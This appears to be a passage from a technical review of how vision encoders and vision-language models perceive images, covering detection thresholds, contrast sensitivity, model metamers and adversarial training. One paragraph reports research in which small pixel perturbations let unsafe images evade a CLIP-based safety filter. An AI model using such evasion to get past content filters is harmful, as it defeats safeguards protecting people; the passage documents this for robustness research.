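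A change that a model doesn't report can still affect its answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average JPEG threshold of about 98 out of 100, which is severe compression. When Chen and colleagues compressed other images to level 98 and asked ordinary questions about them, such as how many objects they contained, an average of 16% of the model's answers changed, so the compression had clearly reached the language model despite the high threshold. GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers didn't change when the images were compressed to just below each model's own threshold.

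A model can also report a difference when changes it would not report individually are combined. Chen and colleagues picked images for which Qwen2.5-VL-72B had above-average thresholds, so it should not have reported an average-sized change in brightness or contrast alone. When they made both changes at once, the model reported a difference for 79% of the images.

"Not noticeably different" is a weaker relation than "same representation". If images A and B have the same representation, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. But an observer may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, yet able to tell A from C. JNDs therefore do not sort images into separate sets the way exact metamers do.

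### Contrast sensitivity in model answers

Vision scientists have measured people's sensitivity to contrast in great detail. Contrast is the size of the variation between light and dark relative to the average brightness. Spatial frequency is how finely the pattern varies, measured in cycles of light and dark per degree of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees). For each frequency, experimenters find the lowest contrast a person can detect. Sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 gives a sensitivity of 100. In people, the resulting curve, called the contrast sensitivity function, is highest at middle frequencies and falls off for very coarse and very fine patterns.

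Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues estimated this curve for eight open VLMs from the models' answers alone in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They made images of random noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies, up to 32 cycles per degree, at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. They asked the models 25 versions of the question "Is there a pattern on the image?", using ten different noise images for each combination of frequency, contrast and wording.

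They fitted a Weibull function, P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β), to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c. Here α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold was the contrast at which P reached 50%.

None of the models matched the human curve in both shape and height. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but the 7B version reached only 0.31. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest in height, with a root-mean-square error of 109.8, but its correlation was 0.54. The other models' errors were between 125 and 132 even though their curves had quite different shapes, so the error probably mainly reflects how far the models fall short of people's peak sensitivity. Most of the shortfall was at low frequencies, and some models were more sensitive than people at high frequencies.

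The wording of the question changed the results, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. Some of the 25 versions differ in meaning. For example, "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a design on the image?" could reasonably get different answers for a picture of random noise. LLaVA-1.5 was more consistent, but that alone doesn't show good detection, since a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent.

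The fitted function also assumes no false alarms, because P(0) is always 0. Its 50% "yes" threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed d′. The threshold corresponds to a d′ of about 2 if a model answers "yes" to 2% of blank images, but only 0.5 if it answers "yes" to 31% of them. By contrast, 75% correct in a two-alternative forced choice corresponds to a d′ of about 1, however willing the observer is to say "yes".

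The curves still seem to capture something about how the models process images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B on photographs with one band of frequencies removed at a time, keeping the overall amount of distortion constant. Classification accuracy fell most when they removed the frequencies to which the model had seemed most sensitive. Adding noise at those frequencies reduced accuracy even more.

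### Contrast in encoder vectors

Researchers can compare encoder vectors directly instead of asking the model questions. If the model is open, they can also use its derivatives to predict which small changes to an image will affect the vector most. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from 45 image encoders, including versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), DINOv2, the image segmentation model SAM, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

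For each pair of images, they calculated the angle between the two vectors and rescaled it so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means the opposite direction. They tried several distance measures and kept this one because it agreed best with human data, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the encoders match human perception.

An encoder produces the same vector every time it receives the same image, so its output has no random variation that could set a threshold. Cai and colleagues avoided choosing a cut-off. If an encoder detected contrast the way people do, the vectors for patterns at the human threshold would all be at about the same angle from the vector for a blank image, whatever the patterns' frequency, and the angle would grow as contrast rose.

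To score this, they multiplied the human threshold at each frequency by factors between 0.5 and 2, measured the angle each time, and calculated the rank correlation between the factors and the angles, which would be 1 for a perfect match. They used the same method to test the effects of a pattern's brightness and size.

In the detection tests, no encoder matched the human curve across frequencies. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder responded most strongly to middle frequencies, as people do, while OpenCLIP's response was irregular. All the encoders discussed in detail lost sensitivity faster than people do as images got dimmer. People see larger patches more easily, and only DINOv2 came close to this pattern.

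The encoders matched people better on masking, in which a strong background pattern makes a fainter one harder to see. People need more contrast in the faint pattern as the background gets stronger, and the responses of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP rose at roughly the same rate. Some versions of these encoders matched the human data at least as well as ColorVideoVDP, a program designed to imitate early human vision. Cai and colleagues suggest that the encoders did better on masking because photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background.

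The last test adapted a classic adjustment experiment, in which people changed the contrast of one striped pattern until it appeared to match another with stripes of a different width. At high contrasts, they set the two to nearly the same physical contrast, whatever the stripe widths. For the encoders, a computer searched for the contrast at which the second pattern was as far from a blank image as the first in the encoder's representation. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced the human settings, except that both underweighted very coarse patterns.

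### Where answers and vectors disagree

Chen and colleagues also compared encoder vectors, using the cosine of the angle between them. In a pilot, they changed the contrast of 50 photographs in steps and compared each altered image's vector with the original's. For four encoders, the two vectors were slightly more similar at step 10 than at step 5, although people could see the change from about step 6. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of blind spots in the encoders.

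The way they altered the contrast may explain part of it. They replaced each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − 0.5))), and lowered k from 5 to 0.5 over the 50 steps. The slope of this function at mid-grey is k/4. At step 5, k is about 4.6, which makes contrast between mid-grey tones 16% stronger than in the original. At step 10, k is about 4.2 and the increase is only 4%. So a photograph with mostly middle tones may really be closer to its original at step 10.

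A later comparison by Chen and colleagues shows a clearer conflict between vectors and answers. When they blurred images or changed their colour, the vectors of InternViT-300M, the smaller of two related encoders, changed the most. But InternVL2.5-8B, a VLM that uses this encoder, had higher thresholds for noticing these changes than the 38B and 78B versions, which use the larger InternViT-6B.

| Model | Encoder | Blur threshold | Colour threshold |
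|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternViT-300M | 2.07 | 21.10 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | InternViT-6B | 1.87 | 13.53 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | InternViT-6B | 1.77 | 17.46 |

VLMs with the same type of encoder can also have very different thresholds. LLaVA-OneVision-72B detected blur at step 2.86, while the 7B version, which gave many invalid answers, detected it only at step 47.69. An encoder distance can't predict this gap. It also can't predict the effects of question wording, because the image vectors are the same whatever the question.

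Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found from models' answers that the models are less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and Cai and colleagues found the same in the vectors of many encoders. Both studies had to assume how many pixels make up a degree of visual angle, since a model has no viewing distance. Cai and colleagues note that a different assumption would shift a model's sensitivity curve along the frequency axis.

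### Ranking pictures by contrast and colour

Newer models have superseded the VLMs in these threshold studies (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5), so current VLMs may have different thresholds from those above. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a later group: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1, InternVL-3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Newer models have since superseded the four proprietary ones too.

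The images showed ten scenes, each rendered by seven methods for fitting a wide range of brightness onto an ordinary display. For every pair of renderings of a scene, the model had to choose which had higher contrast, which was more colourful and which was better overall. Twenty people had already compared the same renderings on a calibrated screen in a dark room.

Mehmood and colleagues converted the choices into scores with Thurstone's 1927 method, which places two images further apart on a scale the more consistently observers choose one over the other. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model's ordering of the seven methods and people's ordering.

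| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.54–0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Grok-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.54–0.64 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 |

No model agreed closely with people on all three questions. The correlations are uncertain because each compares only seven items. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.75 for contrast falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). With 18 correlations in the table, about one would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if the models' rankings were unrelated to people's.

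Mehmood and colleagues repeated every comparison three times to see how stable the choices were. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable on all three questions. Its choices about contrast varied in only 1.9% of cases, but its contrast ranking agreed only moderately with people's. GPT-5.2 varied more, in 7.6% of its overall preferences, and its ranking came closest to people's.

The models also differed in how they combined contrast and colour when choosing the better image. People's preferences depended more on colourfulness than on contrast, as did those of Qwen3-VL, Gemini and InternVL. GPT-5.2 gave more weight to contrast, although its order of preference was the most human-like, and Grok-4.1 relied heavily on contrast.

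People could see most of these differences, so the rankings provide little evidence about the smallest change a model can detect. For several models, agreement on contrast was better in scenes where people found the seven renderings easier to tell apart.

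## Images matched inside a model and shown to people

A same-or-different test covers only the image pairs a researcher thinks to include. Some images that a model represents almost identically may look unlike anything people would photograph, so a test made of photographs would miss them. With an open model, a computer can search for such images. Given a photograph, it looks for a different image that produces nearly the same activations at one stage of the model. This image is called a model metamer, and people then say what they see in it.

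Feather, Durango and colleagues introduced this test in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). People could recognise metamers from a network's early layers but not from its deepest ones. Feather and colleagues published a larger follow-up study in 2023.

### How to make a model metamer

The procedure starts with a reference photograph, a model and a choice of stage.

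1. Feed the photograph to the model and record its activations at the chosen stage, A.
2. Make an image of random noise.
3. Feed this image to the model and record its activations at the same stage, A′.
4. Calculate the error, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖. This is the distance between the two lists of activations, divided by the length of A.
5. Calculate how the error depends on each pixel value (the gradient), and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it.
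6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then check the match.

Here, unlike in training, gradient descent changes only the image and leaves the network's weights fixed. Feather and colleagues started from noise to avoid favouring any type of object. They ran 24,000 steps for each metamer and halved the maximum step size every 3,000 steps.

In the two-receptor eye, for example, the light (1, 2, 1) produces the responses (2, 2). Suppose the search starts from the light (2, 0.5, 0), which produces (2.25, 0.25), an error of 62.5%. Gradient descent changes the light to (1.5, 1, 1.5), which produces exactly (2, 2). The search compares only responses, so it does not favour (1, 2, 1) itself, and another starting light could lead to another metamer.

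Many neural networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Their gradient is then also zero, which gives the search no direction for changing the image. Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the gradient as 1 for these units at the matched stage. In networks with connections that skip layers, they matched only stages where all the branches rejoin, so that no information could bypass the matched stage.

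The search never reaches an error of exactly zero, so the team set two conditions for success. First, the metamer's activations had to be more similar to the reference's than chance would explain, based on a million random pairs of training images. This had to hold on three measures: two kinds of correlation and the signal-to-noise ratio, which in decibels is −20 log₁₀ of the error (20 decibels for an error of 10%, 40 for 1%). Second, the model had to put the metamer and the reference in the same category. For models that don't classify images, the team trained a simple classifier on top.

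Matching better than random pairs is a fairly weak test, since two unrelated photographs may have very different activations. But most matches were much better than random pairs, with correlations close to 1, and the remaining variation in quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Poor matching therefore doesn't seem to explain the results below.

### Why people name the image

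To follow the colour-matching experiments exactly, researchers would ask people whether the metamer and the photograph look identical. Feather and colleagues considered this test too sensitive for most networks. Someone comparing two pictures of a dog can use any difference between them, such as the angle of its head, but a network trained only to name objects rarely needs such details. The researchers therefore asked people to name the object instead. If a network discards only what people ignore when naming objects, people should name the same object in the metamer and the photograph.

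The rate of "same" judgements can also vary between experiments. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, people judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same as the originals in the main experiment and 54.5% in a later one, although both experiments used the same generator and drew participants from the same population.

A model can pass the naming test because its metamers look just like the photograph, as they often do at early stages, or because they look different but still clearly show the same kind of object. Passing proves little by itself, because a model that copies every pixel would also pass.

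Failing the recognition test is more informative than passing it. If people can't recognise a metamer, they could also tell it apart from the photograph, so the model would fail the stricter test too. The model gives matching representations to images that people can tell apart, so it can't be a full account of how people recognise objects. The brain may still contain a similar representation alongside others. Feather and colleagues give an example from hearing, where there is good evidence that people use averages of sound over time, but speech metamers that match only those averages are unrecognisable.

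### Ten networks, including two CLIP encoders

Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

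The participants worked online, about 20 per experiment. They had to get 7 out of 12 trials right in a practice round that included metamers, and 15 out of 16 easy trials right during the experiment. This screening should, if anything, have raised the recognition rates. On unaltered photographs, people did at least as well as in an earlier laboratory version, where accuracy was about 89%.

Five of the ten networks had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The other five had trained on larger datasets and included two CLIP encoders. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and the other was a vision transformer, which splits it into patches.

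For all ten networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers matched at later stages, and were close to guessing at the latest stages. Many of these latest-stage metamers looked like noise. People's mistakes showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that the metamers didn't resemble a particular wrong category. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs, which the procedure requires.

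The test seems fair to CLIP, even though CLIP was not trained to sort pictures into 16 categories. A caption usually mentions the main object in a photograph, so an encoder that matches photographs to captions has to keep information about that object. A classifier could read this information from the CLIP encoders' activations, but the encoders gave nearly the same activations to images in which people saw no object.

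### Which changes to a network help

Training with labels could have caused this, because it rewards a network for ignoring everything except the category. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Their training rewards them for giving similar vectors to different versions of one photograph, such as two crops of it. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages than networks trained with labels, but recognition again fell close to chance by the end of the network.

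Another possible explanation was that networks often rely on texture more than people do. They rely on it less after training on pictures repainted in the style of various paintings, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. But people found the metamers of two networks trained this way just as hard to recognise as those of the standard versions.

All five adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers than the standard versions. At each step, adversarial training calculates a small change to the training image that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. In one version, no pixel value could change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers more recognisable.

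Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers of these networks less well than natural photographs. The 16-way choice probably makes the results look better than they are, because people can score above chance even when images are badly distorted. Favouring smooth images during the search also made a standard network's metamers easier for people to recognise, though adversarial training helped more.

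Changing the network's structure had a more limited effect. Many networks shrink their internal maps by keeping only some of the values, which can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. Blurring the maps first reduces it. Adding this blurring to the network AlexNet made its metamers much more recognisable at intermediate stages, but improved them little at the final stages.

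### What predicts whether people recognise a metamer

Feather and colleagues also compared human recognition of the images with other measures used to assess networks. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the networks in the same order.

| Measure compared with recognition by people | Rank correlation | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the same metamers by other networks | at least 0.86 | yes |
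| Resistance to adversarial changes, 26 networks | 0.73 | yes |
| Resistance to adversarial changes, 25 adversarially trained networks | 0.31 | no |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | −0.16 | no |
| Accuracy on other unusual images, such as silhouettes | −0.17 | no |
| Prediction of brain responses, area V1 | 0.10 | no |
| Prediction of brain responses, area V2 | 0.13 | no |
| Prediction of brain responses, area V4 | 0.40 | no |
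| Prediction of brain responses, inferior temporal cortex | 0.45 | no |

The correlation of 0.73 comes mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to adversarial changes did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. This makes sense because adversarial changes test whether a network separates images that look the same to people, while metamers test whether it merges images that people can tell apart.

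The brain-response scores measure how well a network's activations predict recordings from the visual areas of macaque monkeys. Their correlations with metamer recognition for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two later areas in the visual pathway, would probably have been significant without the correction for testing several areas. There may therefore be a modest relationship. But given random measurement error, the correlation for the inferior temporal cortex could have been as high as about 0.92, so the scores don't account for most of the differences between networks in metamer recognition. At the time of the experiments, the five ImageNet networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of this kind, and people could not recognise their late-stage metamers either.

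How well other networks recognised a model's metamers was by far the best predictor of how well people did. Other networks usually couldn't classify metamers from the late stages of a standard network, and where they could, people generally could too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances, which neither people nor other networks share. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these, because other networks also recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often.

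People may have peculiar invariances of their own. If one person's metamers could be unrecognisable to another person, the results would not point to a difference between people and networks. Nobody can test this directly, because finding metamers requires a system's activations and gradients, which aren't available for a person. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and structure reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them to that degree. This doesn't show that people lack them.

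### Matching one photograph to another

The search can also start from a second photograph instead of noise. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) did this with ImageBind, a model that relates images to text, sound and other data. Its image encoder, from OpenCLIP, turns 150,528 pixel values into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The researchers changed one photograph until its vector nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph, which took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps.

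The changes were so small that photographs of cats still looked like cats, but ImageBind classified them as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Altered pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all had nearly the same vector as a picture of a boy with a fish. The method also worked on five other types of vision transformer.

Each altered picture shows both ways a model can differ from people. The altered cat picture looks nothing like a racing car, but the encoder gives the two images matching vectors. The altered picture also looks the same as the original cat photograph, but the encoder gives those two images very different vectors, even though people probably couldn't tell them apart. Salman and colleagues call such pairs visually indistinguishable, based on the images themselves and the very small pixel differences. A forced-choice test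 with people would be stronger evidence.

Small changes can have large effects because an image has many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up all 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. If every value changes by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 150. Random changes would mostly cancel out. Salman and colleagues found that ImageBind's vector changed about 100 times as fast along the directions chosen by their search as along random ones.

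The model turns an image's 150,528 pixel values into a vector of only 1,024 numbers, so at least 149,504 independent directions of small change to the pixels leave the vector the same, to a first approximation. Changing the image along these directions, and recalculating them as it changes, can produce a very different picture with nearly the same vector.

These images were matched on a single vector each. A VLM that reads the encoder's patch vectors, as LLaVA does, might still receive different inputs for the cat and the racing car.

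### Adversarially trained CLIP encoders

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, also trained CLIP adversarially, without using labels. For each photograph, their method searches for a change of at most 4/255 per pixel value that moves the encoder's vector as far as possible from the vector the original CLIP gave the unaltered photograph. Training then moves the encoder's vector back toward the original CLIP's vector. Because the new encoder's vectors stay close to the original's, it can replace the original encoder in a VLM.

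Croce and colleagues then searched for images that matched a photograph's vector, starting from noisy grey images. The search produced noise with the ordinary encoder, but with the adversarially trained one it produced images with roughly the right objects, colours and layout. Even some of the small text was recovered, although the vector had only 640 numbers. Different starting images led to slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene, changes that people also tend to ignore when they say what a picture shows.

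This looks like a CLIP encoder whose metamers people can recognise, but the evidence is weaker than for the networks above. Croce and colleagues give example images and a numerical measure of reconstruction quality, whereas the earlier experiments had people choose among 16 categories. Their search also matched only the direction of the vector. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so they would count as a perfect match, but their error under the metamer procedure is 100%. This makes no difference when scoring captions, because CLIP uses only the direction.

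Adversarial training also made CLIP match people's similarity judgements more often on images that nobody had optimised. In the NIGHTS dataset, people saw a reference image and chose which of two others was more similar to it. One CLIP encoder matched their choices 87.2% of the time before adversarial training and 90.6% afterwards, or 92.3% with a version of the training that uses labels. All the CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested improved on this measure, but they became less accurate at classifying ordinary photographs.

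### Matching several models at once

If most of a network's odd metamers come from invariances specific to that network, an image that several networks match to the same photograph should be easier to recognise. For example, many lights give the small eye the responses (2, 2), and many give the two-sensor camera (1, 1), but only the light (1, 2, 1) produces both. With real networks, some metamers will usually remain, and these show the invariances the networks share.

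Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this with groups of three or four networks. Their search reduced the error for one network for ten steps, then for the next network for ten, and so on for 40,000 steps. They matched stages 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network and measured how often about 25 other networks classified the metamers correctly.

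Groups of convolutional networks, with or without adversarial training, produced late-stage metamers that other networks often recognised. Other networks did not often recognise those from groups of vision transformers, which also looked unnatural. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues report an average late-stage recognition rate of about 42%, compared with under 20% in most of their earlier experiments, but the rate varied widely between the recognising networks.

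The claim that the metamers from convolutional networks are more human-like is an inference, because networks, not people, scored them. Other networks did predict people's recognition well in the 2023 study, but those metamers came from a search that used only one network. A search that uses four networks may find patterns that similar networks respond to and people don't. The latest stage matched was also only 80% of the way through each network, and the worst results in the 2023 study came from the final stages.

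Recognisable metamers from a group of models are also weak evidence about any one model in it. The eye and the camera together determine the light exactly, but each alone responds identically to many different lights. A VLM normally has one vision encoder, so that encoder's invariances matter even if no other encoder shares them.

### Do unrecognisable metamers matter?

Cameras almost never produce the noise-like images that these searches find, so a VLM that works well on photographs could have countless unrecognisable metamers without ever making a mistake because of them. Feather and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that networks often agree with people on natural images and sounds, but that training leaves open how a network will respond to anything else, and they find it unsurprising that two systems can behave alike on photographs and differently elsewhere.

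The argument is weaker when the network is meant to explain human vision. People can look at noise and see that it is not a dog, so a theory of how they recognise dogs has to cover noise too. The metamers also reveal differences between networks that mostly don't show up in brain-prediction scores.

It also fails when someone is deliberately looking for such images. Croce and colleagues tested a filter used to remove unsafe pictures from LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models. The filter works from CLIP vectors and caught 99.6% of the unsafe pictures. When the team changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 to move the pictures' vectors towards those of safe pictures, it caught only 28.2%. A filter based on adversarially trained CLIP dropped from 98.4% to 82.8%. The altered images were ordinary pictures with small changes, so a rule that rejects unnatural-looking images might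 not have caught them.

Some applications also change an image or sound to suit a model, with no attacker involved. Feather and colleagues mention using a model to clean up noisy signals. If noise and speech produce the same activations in the model, a program that relies on those activations may accept noise as a good result.

How much metamers matter for a VLM therefore depends on where its images come from. If it will receive ordinary photographs, the same-or-different tests and the comparisons of answers with encoder vectors are more informative than metamers, because they use images closer to those photographs.

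### Testing a complete VLM

A limited search found no study in which people judged metamers of a complete VLM that answers in words. The studies above tested vision encoders or other image networks, and *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* was about images that people, rather than a VLM, treat as the same.

The CLIP results may not carry over to a VLM that contains a CLIP encoder. The CLIP vision transformer in the 2023 study, ViT-B/32, reduces 150,528 pixel values to 38,400 numbers (50 vectors of 768), so it must give some different images the same representation. LLaVA takes more numbers from its encoder than the input has pixel values, so the size of the representation doesn't force any two images to match. The encoder may still respond so weakly to some changes that very different images get nearly the same representation.

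For an open VLM, a researcher could run the same search on the image vectors that enter the language model. If the match were close enough, it would hold for any question about the image. Matching only the answer would be much easier but would show less, since many different pictures would lead the VLM to answer "yes" when asked whether there is a dog. After the search, people and the VLM could choose among the same 16 categories for each metamer. The VLM's choices would also show whether the small error left by the search affects its answers.

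## When many images share one representation

When a stage of a model gives several images the same representation, a search for an image that matches that representation could return any of them. The starting image, the loss function and any preference for natural-looking pictures all affect which one it returns. Two researchers can therefore study the same stage of the same model, find images that match equally well, and disagree about whether the stage's invariances are like a person's.

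### One response, many lights

For the two-receptor eye, the preimage of the response (2, 2) is the set of lights (1 + t, 2 − 2t, 1 + t) with t between −1 and 1. Outside that range, some wavelength would need negative power. Someone who knows only the response needs a rule for choosing t.

One common rule is to choose the match with the smallest sum of squared powers. That sum is 2(1 + t)² + (2 − 2t)² = 6 − 4t + 6t², which is lowest at t = 1/3. This gives the light (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), with equal power at every wavelength. The equal power comes entirely from the rule, since (0, 4, 0) produces the same response.

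Gradient descent on the squared error also follows an implicit rule. Each step adds or subtracts multiples of receptor A's sensitivities, (1, 0.5, 0), and receptor B's, (0, 0.5, 1). Neither has any component along the invisible direction (1, −2, 1), so gradient descent never changes the light along that direction. If it starts from (1.5, 0, 1.5), it adds a third of each receptor's sensitivities and stops at about (1.83, 0.33, 1.83). This is the smallest match plus (0.5, −1, 0.5), the invisible part of the starting light.

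Suppose the camera with one short and one long sensor now compares each match with the original light, (1, 2, 1), and registers a difference only if a sensor's response changes by more than 0.5.

| How the match was chosen | Light | Change in camera's response | Camera's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest match | (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) | 0.33 | same |
| Gradient descent from (1.5, 0, 1.5) | (1.83, 0.33, 1.83) | 0.83 | different |
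| Furthest from the original | (2, 0, 2) or (0, 4, 0) | 1 | different |

The eye is the same in every row, and all the matches are exact. Only the rule for choosing a match changes the verdict.

### Starting points in neural networks

The first step of a vision transformer, which turns each image patch into a vector, is linear, like the first step in the eye. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that when a patch has more pixel values than its vector has numbers, some changes to the pixels leave the vector unchanged. In the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, each patch has 3,072 pixel values and becomes a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of change have no effect on the vector.

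Plain gradient descent never moves the image along these directions, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. A search that starts from random noise therefore keeps about three quarters of that noise, whatever the later layers do, so the noisy look of such metamers comes partly from the search. This need not happen with LLaVA's encoder, because its first step is large enough to preserve all the information in the image.

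In later layers, the invisible directions change as the image changes, so the search doesn't preserve a fixed part of its starting image. The starting image can still strongly affect how the result looks. When Salman and colleagues started from photographs of cats, the results looked like cats even after their vectors matched those of unrelated pictures.

### How the loss function changed the verdict

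Earlier studies disagreed about whether the late layers of ordinary networks have human-like invariances. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argued that the main reason was the loss function used to find the matches. They wrote the loss as

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where g is the network's forward map, x_t is the target photograph and x is the image being changed. The first term is the same error as in the metamer search. R is a regulariser, an extra term that favours some matches over others, and λ sets its weight. They compared three versions:

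- With no regulariser, R is zero.
- A "human-leaning" regulariser favours images that look meaningful to people. In the main results, it did this by requiring the match to survive small changes in colour, scale and rotation.
- An "adversarial" regulariser rewards the image for looking different from the photograph. It measures the difference with LPIPS, which compares activations in the early layers of an image classifier and is widely used to approximate human judgements.

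For each network, the researchers took 100 photographs. For each photograph, they started with random noise and adjusted it to match the photograph's representation in the layer before the output. The alignment score is the share of the resulting images that were closer to the photograph than to the starting noise, according to LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. CIFAR-10 in the table is a dataset of very small pictures in ten categories.

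| Network | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, standard | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |

VGG16 appears to share almost no invariances with people under one loss and a fair number under another. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the human-leaning regulariser overestimates alignment. This fits the CIFAR-10 networks and two of the three standard ImageNet networks, but the scores of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks barely changed.

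People judged only the images made without a regulariser. In one test, online workers saw a match and chose whether the photograph or the starting noise looked more like it. For the ImageNet version of ResNet50, they chose the photograph 99.5% of the time when the network was adversarially trained and 5.3% when it was standard. Guessing would give 50%, so people consistently thought the standard network's matches looked more like the starting noise.

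This test is lenient, because a smear of the right colours may look more like the photograph than noise does. In a harder test, workers paired matches with three photographs chosen to look similar. They got 97.1% right for the adversarially trained ResNet50, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The near-zero scores in the last column are less convincing. LPIPS both guided the search and scored the results, so the search could have exploited quirks of LPIPS that people don't share. LPIPS also gave lower scores than people did. On the same test, the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored about 54% with LPIPS and 99.5% with human judges. The scores suggest that very different-looking matches exist for every network, but confirming this would require human judgements.

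Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser. They also report that the choice of starting image made little difference. The comparison they present used two strengths of random noise with the adversarial regulariser, where most scores were close to zero, so it provides little evidence about starting from a photograph.

### Searching for varied matches

Repeating a search from different random starts can leave much of the preimage unexplored, because the runs can keep ending at the same place. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) showed this with a model of a complex cell in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. Complex cells are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain width and angle, wherever the light and dark bars fall. The model cell responded slightly more strongly to one position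 of the bars, although every position produced at least 80% of its maximum response. Four of six searches for the strongest response ended at that position.

Cadena and colleagues instead searched for a batch of images at once. They rewarded strong responses, a natural appearance and a large distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Rewarding the average distance would not work as well. For the small eye, the four matching lights with the largest average distance are two copies of (0, 4, 0) and two of (2, 0, 2), with nothing in between. Maximising the smallest distance spaces them evenly, at t = −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.

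The researchers increased the weight on variety as far as they could while keeping the average response above 90% of its maximum. In one layer of the network VGG-19, this made the closest pair of images at least twice as far apart as in an ordinary search, and up to 100 times as far apart for some units. Units in a network with random weights were much less invariant, so training must have produced most of the invariance.

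*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that looks for images as different as possible from a reference while trying to preserve the response of one unit, such as the output unit for "cup". The difference is measured either in pixels or in activations at an earlier layer. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts 4,096 numbers that an image generator turns into a picture, so the method needs no gradients.

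The team also used Feather and colleagues' procedure to make metamers of the same 120 photographs, and had other networks classify both sets. These are the late-layer results for adversarially trained classifying networks.

| Source of the images | Metamers recognised | Stretch-and-Squeeze images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 12% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 99% | 89% |

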